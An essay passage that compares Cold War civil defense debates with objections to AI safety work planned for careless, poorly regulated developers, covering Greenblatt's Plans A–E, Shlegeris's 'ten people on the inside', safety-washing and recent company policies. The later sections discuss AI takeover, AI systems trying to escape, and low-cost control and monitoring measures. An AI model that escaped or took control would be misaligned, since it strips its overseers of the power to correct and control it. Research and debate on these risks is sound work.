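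A larger program might not have settled the question either. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, and that shelters would have reduced American deaths in it from 60 million to 45 million. The shelters would have saved 150,000 lives on average. If they had raised the chance of war to 1.33 percent, they would have saved none. No historian could detect a change of a third of a percentage point in the probability of a war that never happened.

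The remaining arguments, about mechanism, apply much more to some shelters than to others. Underground cities built so that a president could threaten a first strike would have given Soviet leaders good reason to be afraid. A basement with thick walls and two weeks of canned food would have given them very little, especially since their defense minister called such places coffins. Such a basement would also have been most useful in the accidental war Kennedy described, where it could not have influenced anyone's decision to attack.

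## Evacuation plans and household advice in the 1970s and 1980s

The argument about civil defense returned in January 1974, when the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, announced that the country would develop long-range missiles of unprecedented accuracy. An accurate missile can destroy a Soviet silo with a smaller warhead, so officials resumed discussing a limited nuclear war that would mostly spare cities. Schlesinger wrote that moving people away from military bases and sheltering the rest could keep deaths from fallout well under a million. He also told senators that they could not dismiss limited attacks by assuming that huge numbers of civilians would die. Critics in 1961 had to guess that shelters would make leaders readier for war, but Schlesinger was now openly using low estimates of civilian deaths to argue that a limited war was a realistic possibility.

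### Three physicists and two different wars

The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell quoted both of Schlesinger's statements in *Civil defense in limited war* (1976), a debate in the magazine *Physics Today*. Drell argued against a large civil defense program, and the physicists Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner argued for one.

Broyles and Wigner relied on a National Security Council study of an attack in which the Soviet Union aimed two-thirds of its destructive force at civilians. Without preparation, the attack would kill 45 percent of Americans. Plans to evacuate the cities would cost about $500 million and reduce deaths to 11 percent. Blast shelters would cost $35 billion and reduce them to 5.5 percent. Broyles and Wigner put Soviet deaths at under 5 percent if the Soviet Union evacuated its cities, because fewer of its citizens lived in them. They feared a crisis in which the Soviet Union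 moved its people to the countryside and then threatened the United States, which had left its own people exposed.

The Pentagon had estimated that an attack on the 1,054 American missile silos would kill fewer than 800,000 people, assuming that one warhead exploded in the air above each silo and that about a third of Americans spent 30 days in good shelters. Drell calculated that such an attack would destroy well under half of the missiles even if every Soviet warhead worked, so it would make no military sense. After a congressional panel questioned the assumptions, the Pentagon estimated the effects of heavier attacks. One that destroyed 80 percent of the silos would kill 18.3 million people, and the United States could still retaliate with about 210 land-based missiles, its bombers and its submarines.

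These estimates are compatible because they describe different wars. Evacuation could save tens of millions of people from an attack on cities, and a "limited" war could still kill many millions. Drell accepted that sheltering and evacuation could save many lives. He supported the existing program of marking and stocking shelters, as insurance against an accidental launch, a reactor accident or a hurricane, but he objected to evacuation on a huge scale and to the strategy it served.

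The three men also largely agreed about how Moscow would react. Drell warned that an opponent could see rehearsals for evacuating cities as preparation for a first strike. Broyles and Wigner thought so too, and wrote that evacuating during a crisis would "greatly aggravate the situation". They supported evacuating American cities only in response to a Soviet evacuation, and asked why Soviet plans didn't alarm Drell. He replied that the Soviets had manuals but, as far as he knew, had never rehearsed a mass evacuation, and that emigrants would surely have mentioned it if they had. The manuals used American blast distances but changed the unit from miles to kilometers without converting the numbers.

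On Broyles and Wigner's figures, evacuation would cut American deaths to about a quarter, so the chance of war would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit. But a president would order an evacuation only in a crisis, when war was already fairly likely. If the chance was 10 percent, emptying the cities would do net harm if it raised the chance above 41 percent, which is conceivable if Soviet leaders took it as the last step before an attack. If the chance was already above 24 percent, though, evacuation would save American lives on average even if it made war certain. A government that followed this reasoning would be ignoring deaths in other countries.

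Drell also objected that civil defense would frighten people, which is nearly the reverse of the usual objection. Official guidance from 1962 called for a staff of 25 in a shelter for 100 people, with 10 to 12 of them trained in advance. He doubted that the government could recruit so many volunteers without alarming the public about nuclear war, and he thought the fear would damage relations with Moscow just as arms talks were making progress. So greater awareness of a risk doesn't always help prevent it, because frightened voters may demand more missiles rather than disarmament.

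### Reagan's plan to empty the cities

President Carter approved a larger civil defense program in 1978, and in March 1982 President Reagan went further with a seven-year, $4.2 billion plan. In a crisis, 150 million people would leave about 400 likely targets for some 2,000 "host" areas, mostly small rural towns, at least 50 miles away. People who found no room in suitable buildings would dig their own shelters and roof them with doors or logs. Four million essential workers would commute back to the evacuated cities to keep industry running. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) expected 80 percent of Americans to survive, according to *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982), a hostile but detailed account by the Center for Defense Information, a research group led by a retired admiral.

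The plan depended heavily on timing. Some areas would need at least three days to evacuate, and large cities a week. If the missiles came early, they could kill more people on the roads than they would have killed at home. If they came several weeks late, the host towns might run short of food. FEMA's estimate also assumed that the Soviets would attack only once and would not aim at the places where the evacuees had gone.

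The Center argued that the administration wanted to reduce Americans' horror of nuclear war so that the country could intimidate the Soviet Union again. Its evidence includes a remark by Eugene Rostow, Reagan's arms control director, that fear of nuclear war was making people favor "defeatist" policies. But Rostow was talking about the Soviet arms buildup, and the Center itself supplied the connection to civil defense. The Center also argued that in a crisis either side's evacuation could set off a nuclear war. This claim is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

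Supporters of civil defense replied that leaving Americans exposed was itself dangerous. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) argued that if the Soviets could protect their people and the United States could not, Soviet leaders might decide they could attack and survive the response. It said similar protection on both sides would make war less likely. This is also a moral hazard argument, since it holds that protection could make Soviet leaders reckless. Supporters who accept it have to explain why shelters would embolden Soviet leaders but not American ones.

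In 1978 the CIA concluded that Soviet civil defenses would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. This was the best evidence on the point, and it supported neither camp's fears. Heritage reported that the same study expected Soviet casualties in the low tens of millions even with a week or more to prepare. Few governments would accept such losses to win a dispute. The Center pointed out that if the Soviets did evacuate, the United States could send more submarines to sea and put more bombers on alert. That would preserve the threat of retaliation without emptying American cities, though it would leave their residents unprotected if deterrence failed.

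### Towns and hospitals that refused

The Center for Defense Information reported that the plan met stiff resistance and outright rejection as FEMA began to unveil it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Civil Defense Solution*, city officials and local congressmen around Boston called it implausible and wasteful. Facing South's *Duck and Cover* (1982) reports that Marilyn Braun, who ran the emergency office in Greensboro, North Carolina, said the county's only real defense against a missile would be paper. She had discovered that the local evacuation plan barely existed.

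The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected on principle and told its civil defense department to enlist residents in preventing a nuclear war, for example by supporting arms control. It also published a booklet to help them. The council reasoned that a single bomb would destroy the city within seconds, so prevention was the only civil defense that could work, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (3)*. That was probably true for people who stayed at home in the center of Cambridge, but the federal plan was to move them before the bomb fell, and the council's argument doesn't show that evacuation would have failed.

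Most Americans did not share this resistance. In a 1982 Gallup poll that Heritage cites, two-thirds wanted a relocation plan, and 71 percent said they would probably follow one. But Congress granted only $148 million of the $252 million that Reagan requested for 1983, and the program never recovered. A later Heritage paper, *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?*, complained that the administration itself was giving it up.

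Doctors made the most influential case against planning. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), an American group that campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that medical preparations misled people into thinking they could survive a nuclear war, and that voters who thought so would tolerate policies that made war more likely. The group's best-known success, though, was against a separate Pentagon program that asked civilian hospitals to reserve 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a large conventional war overseas.

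PSR and its allies thought such a war would turn nuclear. Coleman (1982) reports in *The Hospital Response* that the Sisters of Mercy in Burlingame, California, told their hospitals not to sign, and that Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City withdrew because it did not want to deceive the public about what medicine could do after a nuclear attack. A member of Cambridge City Hospital's planning board said that joining "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear", according to Baughman's *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan* (1981). The University of California also refused, but it cited state privacy law rather than concerns about war.

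This was a weak place to apply the argument. The Pentagon admitted that a conventional war could escalate, but if it hadn't, the beds would have gone to wounded soldiers who had no say in starting the war. The refusals could have prevented a nuclear war only if a president became more cautious because some California hospitals had not reserved beds. The head of the American Hospital Association said he couldn't understand how anyone believed this. The boycott did little harm to the program. By March 1982, 433 hospitals had promised nearly 36,000 beds, according to Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982), and PSR argued that the military already had far more beds than it admitted.

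The claim about false belief is more plausible for evacuation plans, especially when officials oversold them. T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that everybody would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". But understating the value of preparation can also kill people. *Don't Plan to Die* (1982), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, accused PSR of exaggerating the effects of nuclear war and so persuading people who could have survived not to prepare. The American College of Physicians' *Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents* (1982) was more sensible. It said that medicine could not prepare adequately for nuclear war, but still urged doctors to learn to treat blast, burn and radiation injuries. Honest advice like this removes most of the danger of false confidence while keeping whatever protection is possible.

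Neither side tested whether planning changed what people believed. The Gallup poll shows that Americans wanted a plan, but people can want a plan without thinking that their country should take a greater risk of nuclear war.

### "Protect and Survive" and "Protest and Survive"

Britain already had its own nuclear weapons when NATO decided in December 1979 to station 160 American cruise missiles there. The following month the military historian Michael Howard wrote to *The Times* that the missiles made Britain a likely target for limited Soviet strikes. He called civil defense "an indispensable element of deterrence", because without it nobody would believe that Britain would fight on after such an attack.

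The government already had a booklet of advice for households, *Protect and Survive*. Officials wrote it in 1976 and planned to release it only if war seemed near, but published it in 1980 after speculation about its contents. It showed families how to build a refuge indoors by leaning doors against a wall and piling suitcases and cushions around them. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares the refuge to a den children make from a sofa.

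The historian E. P. Thompson replied to both Howard and the government in *Protest and Survive* (1980), a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) that imitated the booklet's title. He noted that Howard's letter never described what civil defense would consist of or how well it would work. In Howard's scenario, Thompson argued, its real purpose was to keep the survivors of the first strike quiet long enough for the government to launch its own missiles. This reading is uncharitable, but Howard had worried that "political turbulence" after a limited strike would leave Britain without a credible threat of retaliation. Both men thought that protecting civilians would make it easier for Britain to use its weapons, but Howard believed this would deter the Soviet Union, while Thompson believed it would help destroy Britain.

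The government also planned Hard Rock, a national civil defense exercise, for the autumn of 1982, but it never took place. Two county councils had refused to take part by July 1981, and four by that October. According to *Operation Hard Rock* in Hansard, the parliamentary record, 19 eventually declined, including Greater Manchester, Merseyside and the West Midlands. On July 14, 1982, the home secretary, William Whitelaw, postponed the exercise, saying he was not satisfied with local planning (Hansard, 1982).

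Hard Rock's scenario also embarrassed the government. The journalist Duncan Campbell wrote in *Bad Day at Hard Rock* (1982) that almost no major city or American base would be hit. University researchers estimated that even this attack would kill or severely injure 12 million people. A plan that left out the most likely targets prepared emergency workers poorly, so the boycott did less harm than it might have. A minister also pointed out that councils which refused the exercise could still do some planning of their own.

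Official advice helped the peace movement. *Resist and Survive*, a history of the protests in Wales (Laucht and Johnes, 2018), reports that *Protect and Survive* quickly became a target because it suggested that people could survive a nuclear war, and that Thompson's answer played an important part in mobilizing opposition. CND members in Bridgend then published their own study of two hydrogen bombs exploding over south Wales, using grimmer assumptions than the government's. When details of Hard Rock leaked, activists used its list of targets to show people how close they lived to one. This is another example of risk salience, which opponents of civil defense exploited deliberately.

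It is harder to say how much the booklet added to the protests. The cruise missiles, the purchase of Trident submarine missiles and worsening US-Soviet relations would have produced a large movement without it. Laucht and Johnes find that many protesters were also objecting to Margaret Thatcher's government more broadly, including over spending cuts and rising unemployment. Students in Swansea marched to the slogan "jobs not bombs". The booklet gave the campaign a title, a joke and an easy target, but it probably didn't turn many people against nuclear weapons by itself. The protests also don't show how the millions who stayed at home reacted. Some may have found the advice reassuring, as the government hoped.

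### Shelters in countries without the bomb

Switzerland protected its people far more thoroughly than Britain or the United States and had no comparable fight over it. Since the 1960s, Swiss law has required builders to put shelters in new homes or pay toward public ones, and the country now has roughly one shelter place per resident. Finland has similar rules for large buildings and shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Sweden's shelters hold about 7 million. The Swiss quarreled over a civil defense book that the government sent to every household in 1969, but mainly because it portrayed left-wing intellectuals as potential traitors. Broyles and Wigner cite a passage from the book expressing the hope that the main achievement of civil defense will be that nobody ever needs it.

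The most dangerous effect that American critics feared could hardly occur in Switzerland. Because the country had no nuclear missiles, the Soviet Union could not mistake its shelters for preparation for a nuclear first strike, and the shelters could not tempt Swiss leaders to launch one. Political substitution was also unlikely to matter much, because Washington and Moscow would have made the same decisions about their arsenals even if the Swiss had lost interest in disarmament. If shelters saved even a tenth of the Swiss population in a war between other countries, the chance of that war would have to rise by 11 percent to cancel the benefit, and it's hard to see how Swiss shelters could raise it at all.

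Swiss and Nordic shelters caused little political controversy for other reasons too. Military service was a normal part of life for men in these countries, and building shelters into new blocks of flats spread the cost over decades. An American president who asks Congress for billions during a crisis is likely to face opposition whether or not the shelters affect the chance of war. So the absence of protest is weak evidence that the Swiss had thought through how an adversary would respond. The lack of any plausible way for the shelters to provoke an attack is stronger evidence.

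Britain was between these cases. It could start a nuclear war, and the American missiles on its soil gave Moscow a reason to strike early. But households storing tinned food did not make those missiles more threatening. Thompson's argument is strongest against measures the government needed to keep fighting after a first strike, and weakest against advice that helped village families survive fallout.

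European governments have returned to advising households on how to prepare for emergencies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In November 2024, Sweden began mailing every household a new edition of its booklet on crisis and war, and Norway and Finland also issued advice that year. In March 2025, the European Commission proposed encouraging people to keep at least 72 hours of supplies. Much of this advice is useful in a power cut, a flood or a cyberattack, so it is harder to dismiss as preparation for nuclear war. It is also more realistic than *Protect and Survive*, because three days of water will help in most of the emergencies it covers.

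Future doctors and nurses seem much more willing to help than PSR's members were. In a German survey of medical, nursing and paramedic students, *Preparedness, awareness and ownership of young future healthcare professionals*, more than 90 percent said they would take a free course to prepare for a war in which NATO defended a member, and more than 80 percent would join drills. Far fewer wanted a course run by the armed forces, which suggests that some still distinguish between treating casualties and serving a military strategy. Although willing, the students were poorly prepared, averaging only 3.3 on a preparedness scale of 0 to 12. More than half a century after PSR was founded in 1961, Robert Gould's *Countering the Fallacy of a "Bomb Shelter"* revived the group's argument and extended it from nuclear war to threats to the health of the planet.

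European governments now defend preparedness partly as Howard did, by saying that a population able to cope is harder to intimidate. If they are right, preparedness will also make these governments readier to refuse Russian demands. A critic could call this reckless, but the charge is much weaker against a country that would be refusing an ultimatum than against one that might issue it. Now that Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, their choices can affect how a crisis develops more than when they were neutral. Even so, a week's food in a Helsinki flat gives Moscow no reason to fear an attack, and the residents would need it in a war, whoever was to blame.

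## The objection to AI safety work for poorly governed scenarios

Some AI safety researchers prepare for a future they hope to avoid, as Swedish households do when they store water in case of war. They assume that companies will build powerful AI in a hurry, with little regulation, international agreement or willingness to pay for safety, and look for measures that would still reduce the danger. Critics suspect that planning for this future makes it more likely.

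The main danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. At worst, misaligned systems would permanently take control from humanity, an outcome researchers call an AI takeover.

### Plans for different levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sets out a range of possible futures. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies misaligned AI. He orders the plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to give up for safety. With less political will, there is less time for safety work before somebody builds a dangerous system.

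| Plan | Who backs safety work | Time for it | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Develop AI slowly and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead over rivals and spend it on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on safety, then hand over to AI quickly |
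| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Reduce the worst risks with limited computing power, and get safety research out of the AI |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to raise political will |

Handing over means letting AI systems do work that people did before, including further safety research. Plan A is largely prevention, because governments would slow AI development. Plans C and D are protective work, because they assume that development will be rushed. Greenblatt advises going back to prevention under Plan E, where protective work has almost no support.

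Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, and recommended working mainly on Plans C and D. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he ranked second among 413 entries in AI forecasting for 2025. But forecasts that can be checked within a year are a limited guide to the chance of a takeover, so his percentages are rough judgments.

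The size of that gap explains both the work and the objection to it. A researcher who can't bring about an international agreement might still move a company from Plan E to Plan D and save a great many lives in expectation. But if planning for D makes governments even slightly less likely to attempt A, the loss could be larger than the gain.

### Ten people inside a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, had already described something like Plan D in *Ten people on the inside* in January 2025. He wrote that a careful developer might aim for less than a 1 percent chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, but he doubted that competition would allow this. He instead imagined a company that occasionally talks about the risks of AI but has only ten employees who take misalignment seriously.

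The ten employees have little influence, and they can only make firing them harder for the company than leaving them alone. Their measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3 percent of the company's computing power. The measures also have to require almost no effort from colleagues, who would soon undo anything that slowed them down.

He gave them three possible tasks: making it harder for the AI to escape or cause a disaster, trying to produce an AI they could trust to take over their work, and gathering concrete evidence of danger to increase political will. Gathering evidence is a deliberate attempt to make the risk more salient, so even this very pessimistic plan includes some work for prevention.

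People outside the company could help. If one careless company is well ahead, Shlegeris suggested that its more responsible rivals should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader could adopt, even if they then do less to make their own products safer. If several companies are about level, the ten employees should try to stop their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave generally useful research to people elsewhere.

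Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost nothing useful can be done without disturbing other people's work, and guessed that the ten would get more like 0.3 percent of the computing power. Another commenter said 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its own alignment team and then withheld. Shah still thought the ten could do something useful with 0.3 percent, such as checking afterward what the company's AI systems had been doing. Others worried that the company would keep the ten away from its most dangerous project, or stop hiring people like them.

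If these doubts are right, the ten would achieve little, but their work would also give nobody much reason to relax unless someone oversold it.

One reader asked whether fewer safety staff should then resign in protest. Shlegeris said he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depended on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, which already had many. Most former safety staff he had talked to had left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. But another commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A public resignation is one of the few ways an insider can warn voters, and someone who follows Shlegeris's advice gives it up, at least for a while. This loss to prevention could matter more than the work the person stays to do, though it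 isn't moral hazard.

### Making carelessness look normal

The normalization version of the objection is that planning for careless companies makes carelessness look acceptable, or at least inevitable. Some people in AI safety evidently believe this, since it affects what they are willing to discuss.

In January 2025, Greenblatt published *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, which outsiders can check. A high-assurance one would require, among other things, security against hackers working for the most capable governments. He thought no company was likely to achieve that within four years, particularly without a crippling loss of productivity.

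In a comment on the post, Shlegeris wrote that safety researchers concentrate far too much on measures that need a lot of political will. Company employees, he wrote, don't like to say how little delay their employer would tolerate, because it makes the employer sound reckless. People outside the companies, he argued, avoid discussing modest measures because they are afraid of "moving the Overton window", the range of policies people consider acceptable. They also hope that demanding a lot first will make a smaller request seem moderate.

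The fear is reasonable up to a point. If respected safety researchers publish a plan for a company that uses 3 percent of its computing power for safety, other companies might treat 3 percent as a decent standard. A legislator who would have asked for 20 percent might settle for 5 percent.

But the people who would have to react this way mostly haven't heard of the plans. Shlegeris was writing on a specialist forum, and he described the developer as incompetent and unwilling to make much effort. A company could later adopt his measures and announce that it follows the advice of leading safety researchers, leaving out that description. Researchers could make this harder by stating in the same document what a responsible company would do instead, and how much danger would remain if a company took only the low-effort measures.

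Staying silent about poorly governed scenarios also has a drawback. If Shlegeris is right that careless companies will spend little on safety, research on expensive measures won't help the ten employees much, and without research on cheaper ones they will have to improvise.

### Safety staff as cover

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, published in early 2024, Remmelt Ellen argued against safety staff at the leading AI companies. One of Ellen's reasons was "safety-washing". A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to the public.

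This is the use-as-cover objection. Ellen's other reasons don't involve moral hazard. Ellen argued that safety researchers can't keep up as engineers make AI systems more complex and connect them to more of the world. Ellen also argued that techniques for inspecting and aligning AI help companies turn it into products, and that managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to other work.

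Ellen singled out 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that lists jobs at AI companies. A staff member replied that the organization disagreed, and that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers. Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded applicant turns a job down, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it, and the safety-washing will still happen, "just marginally less effectively".

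Ellen answered that it was a mistake to look only at one person's decision, because the public would notice if the whole AI safety community stopped recommending these jobs. That seems right, since a coordinated refusal might have a large effect on a company's reputation even though one unknown researcher's refusal has almost none. But a coordinated refusal would also take away the ten people inside. Companies that care what the AI safety community thinks would lose them first, and the most careless company would lose the least.

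The charge also fits some safety work much better than other work. A company gains most from a large, visible team with impressive publications. The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario are trying not to bother anyone, and their employer would be embarrassed if their budget were reported accurately. Still, he assumes the company pays lip service to the risks, so it would obviously benefit from being able to give a journalist the names of ten sincere employees. They could limit this benefit by refusing to vouch for the company in public.

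### Less pressure for rules

Political substitution would work through legislators and voters. When an AI system invents facts or ignores instructions, people see that the technology is unreliable, and some of them support regulating it. If safety research removes the visible failures, that support may fade, even though more capable systems could still be dangerous in ways nobody has noticed yet. Companies might also respond to each new safety technique by developing AI faster at the same level of risk, which is risk compensation.

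A more uncomfortable version of the objection is that protective work, by preventing smaller accidents, could delay the rules that would prevent a larger one. This assumes that governments will adopt strict and costly measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss, as many researchers expect, according to Mengesha in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* recommends having plans ready for such a moment, most plausibly an AI disaster.

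The chance that an accident will serve as a warning would be a bad reason to let accidents happen. Nobody can be sure that the first serious one will be small, and the people it hurts won't have agreed to be hurt for that purpose. The ten employees are also the people most likely to notice a near miss and write it down. A record of an AI system that tried to escape and failed could be as persuasive as an escape, if the company doesn't suppress it. One of Shlegeris's commenters thought that a very irresponsible company would try to suppress it.

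Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks AI companies should do more to prepare for failure. Their safety policies concentrate on testing AI and restricting its release, and say little about how companies, governments and others would respond together if something went wrong. Mengesha writes that taking failure seriously "does not weaken the case for prevention". This is logically correct, but the objection is about how people will react, which the paper doesn't test.

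### When only careful developers pay for safety

A different argument appeared in 2026, in *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe. It has four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use the AI in their own research.
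- Companies with higher safety standards develop AI more slowly.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe than cautious ones.
- Without much stronger advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safety measures that outside researchers propose.

Suppose researchers show that AI needs an extra round of testing, but no law requires it. Cautious companies do the testing and fall slightly behind. Reckless ones skip it, attract more investment and use their better AI to pull further ahead, and soon one of them leads the field. According to the post, if the safety research had been weaker, the gap would have stayed small, and a cautious company might have taken the lead through luck or a breakthrough.

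The research backfires here because of competition, not moral hazard. The reckless company was always going to race, whether or not it felt protected, and it gains because its rivals slow down.

The second premise is the weakest, as the post says. The post's best example of caution putting a developer at a disadvantage is the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. But that decision followed a dispute with the Defense Department over what Anthropic was willing to do, and safety research doesn't seem to have caused it. The post also concedes that the argument fails if safety measures no longer slow developers down much.

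That is a large concession, because Shlegeris wants cheap measures. A measure that costs almost nothing doesn't put a cautious company at a disadvantage, and even a careless one might adopt it. The argument is therefore a reason to be wary of expensive safety research without regulation, but it supports research for poorly governed scenarios. The post's remedy is to spend more on lobbying and policy, if possible without cutting research.

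### Working on both kinds of plan

People who do this work mostly defend it by saying that the bad scenarios are likely. If one company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris finds it quite plausible that it will be irresponsible. If many companies have powerful AI at once, he thinks it very likely that at least some of them will be irresponsible. The second claim is hard to dispute, since one careless company would be enough to make it true.

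A commenter on the AI Futures Project's latest scenario took the opposite view. The commenter wrote that the situation is so dire that people should put most of their energy into preparing for unlikely futures in which humanity gets lucky, such as one where political will suddenly appears. This can make sense if those futures are the only ones where effort makes a difference. The commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98 percent if the leading companies continue roughly as they are, which leaves almost no room for low-effort measures to help. Greenblatt thinks they could help a good deal. So the two disagree mainly about whether protective work succeeds, and only a little about how people respond to it.

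The scenario is also the best evidence that one person can work on both kinds of plan. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt as one of six authors. Nine months earlier he had advised people to work mainly on Plans C and D, and he still says that Plan A isn't likely to happen, but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. Shlegeris also praised the scenario.

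Some safety work is useful in both well-governed and poorly governed scenarios. Alexander (2026), who helped write parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan's safety does not depend on having trustworthy AI. For about ten years, the two governments would keep AI systems as capable as the best human minds in guarded data centers, on the assumption that some of them might be misaligned. The ten people inside a careless company would start from the same assumption, with far less money. In a comment on *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors says they wrote its supplement on how to align AI from a Plan C perspective. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI systems, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR's job is to prototype the kind of auditing that "could power Plan A- or B+".

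Protective work would still be useful even under Plan A. Plan A estimates that the two governments would find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and a country could use the rest in secret.

None of this rules out moral hazard. Greenblatt stayed committed to prevention while working on Plan D, but he is one unusually well-informed person. The objection is about legislators and executives who may read only a headline. Greenblatt's time is also limited, so the two kinds of work still compete for it.

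The reactions to Plan A show how much the charge of normalization depends on the critic's baseline. To someone at a careless company, a treaty with China is extremely ambitious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favors shutting down the race to superintelligence, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. The commenter who wanted to prepare for lucky futures was harsher, objecting that merely regulating the research would do little to lower the risk of extinction. A rule against planning for anything worse than the best outcome would have stopped the AI Futures Project from publishing Plan A.

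### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Defenders of this work also reply that companies race for money and governments for military and economic advantage, not because they have faith in safety research. If they are right, both would keep racing even if alignment research stopped.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, provided some evidence for this when it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The company describes the policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. The third version dropped that commitment.

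Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

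If moral hazard had caused the decision, we would expect Anthropic to say that its safety methods were now good enough to make a pause unnecessary. Instead, it complained about other companies' lack of protection. This fits both the reply that competition drives the race and the argument that voluntary caution mostly slows the companies that exercise it.

It is weak evidence, though, because companies choose their public reasons carefully, and pressure from rivals is a more respectable excuse than overconfidence. A critic could also call this political substitution, since Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, a form of prevention, while continuing its protective work. But that doesn't show that the protective work led to the decision. Anthropic might have dropped the promise sooner if it had employed no safety researchers to object.

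Anthropic's decision to abandon a preventive promise may well have weakened the norm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and he sums up a common reaction as "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This is normalization, but it came from the abandoned promise, not from anyone publishing a plan for careless companies.

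### Two statements in November

The charge that safety work serves as cover became much more prominent on November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in a sale that raised more than $81 billion. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself. It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

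The accusation is almost the same as Ellen's. Its signatories are well placed to recognize safety-washing, since they include several leaders of AI safety organizations. But their agreement doesn't show how much the branding achieved. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because its products make money, and might have paid as much if it had no reputation for safety. Comparing job applicants who had read about the company's safety work with applicants who hadn't would give better evidence than the signatures do.

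The statement also concerns a whole company's reputation for being careful. Research for poorly governed scenarios is premised on developers not being careful, which is harder to build a brand on. So the statement supports the general claim that companies can use safety as cover, but it is little evidence about the work of Greenblatt and Shlegeris. It also suggests that this cover is limited, because Anthropic's reputation made it the main target.

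OpenAI's proposal of November 30 has more to do with risk compensation. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety and alignment techniques grows.

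The proposal is mild evidence against political substitution. OpenAI has spent years on alignment research, and its leaders are still asking for more prevention. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A skeptic would answer that a company can propose limits to avoid stricter laws, which would again be use as cover. The text isn't enough to settle that, and a few days after its publication there was no record of OpenAI accepting a limit that put it at any disadvantage. OpenAI also gives commercial competition and national security as reasons to keep building, which supports the reply about money and rivalry.

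Of these events, the rule for loosening the limits comes closest to the moral hazard objection, because better safety research would directly allow more capable and potentially more dangerous AI. That isn't necessarily a mistake, but the total risk would increase if developers overestimated their safeguards, and a developer that stands to profit from a higher limit shouldn't be the one to judge its own safeguards.

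## A model of how developers respond to safer AI

Even without a rule like OpenAI's, a developer might respond to better safety research by building more capable AI, because each increase in capability becomes less dangerous to the developer itself. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell works out how far such a developer would go. He offers the model as a way to think about risk compensation in general, with AI as the example, and says he doesn't know whether the effect is large or small for AI.

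### Choosing how far to go

In the model, people outside the company do an amount of safety work *S*. The developer then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

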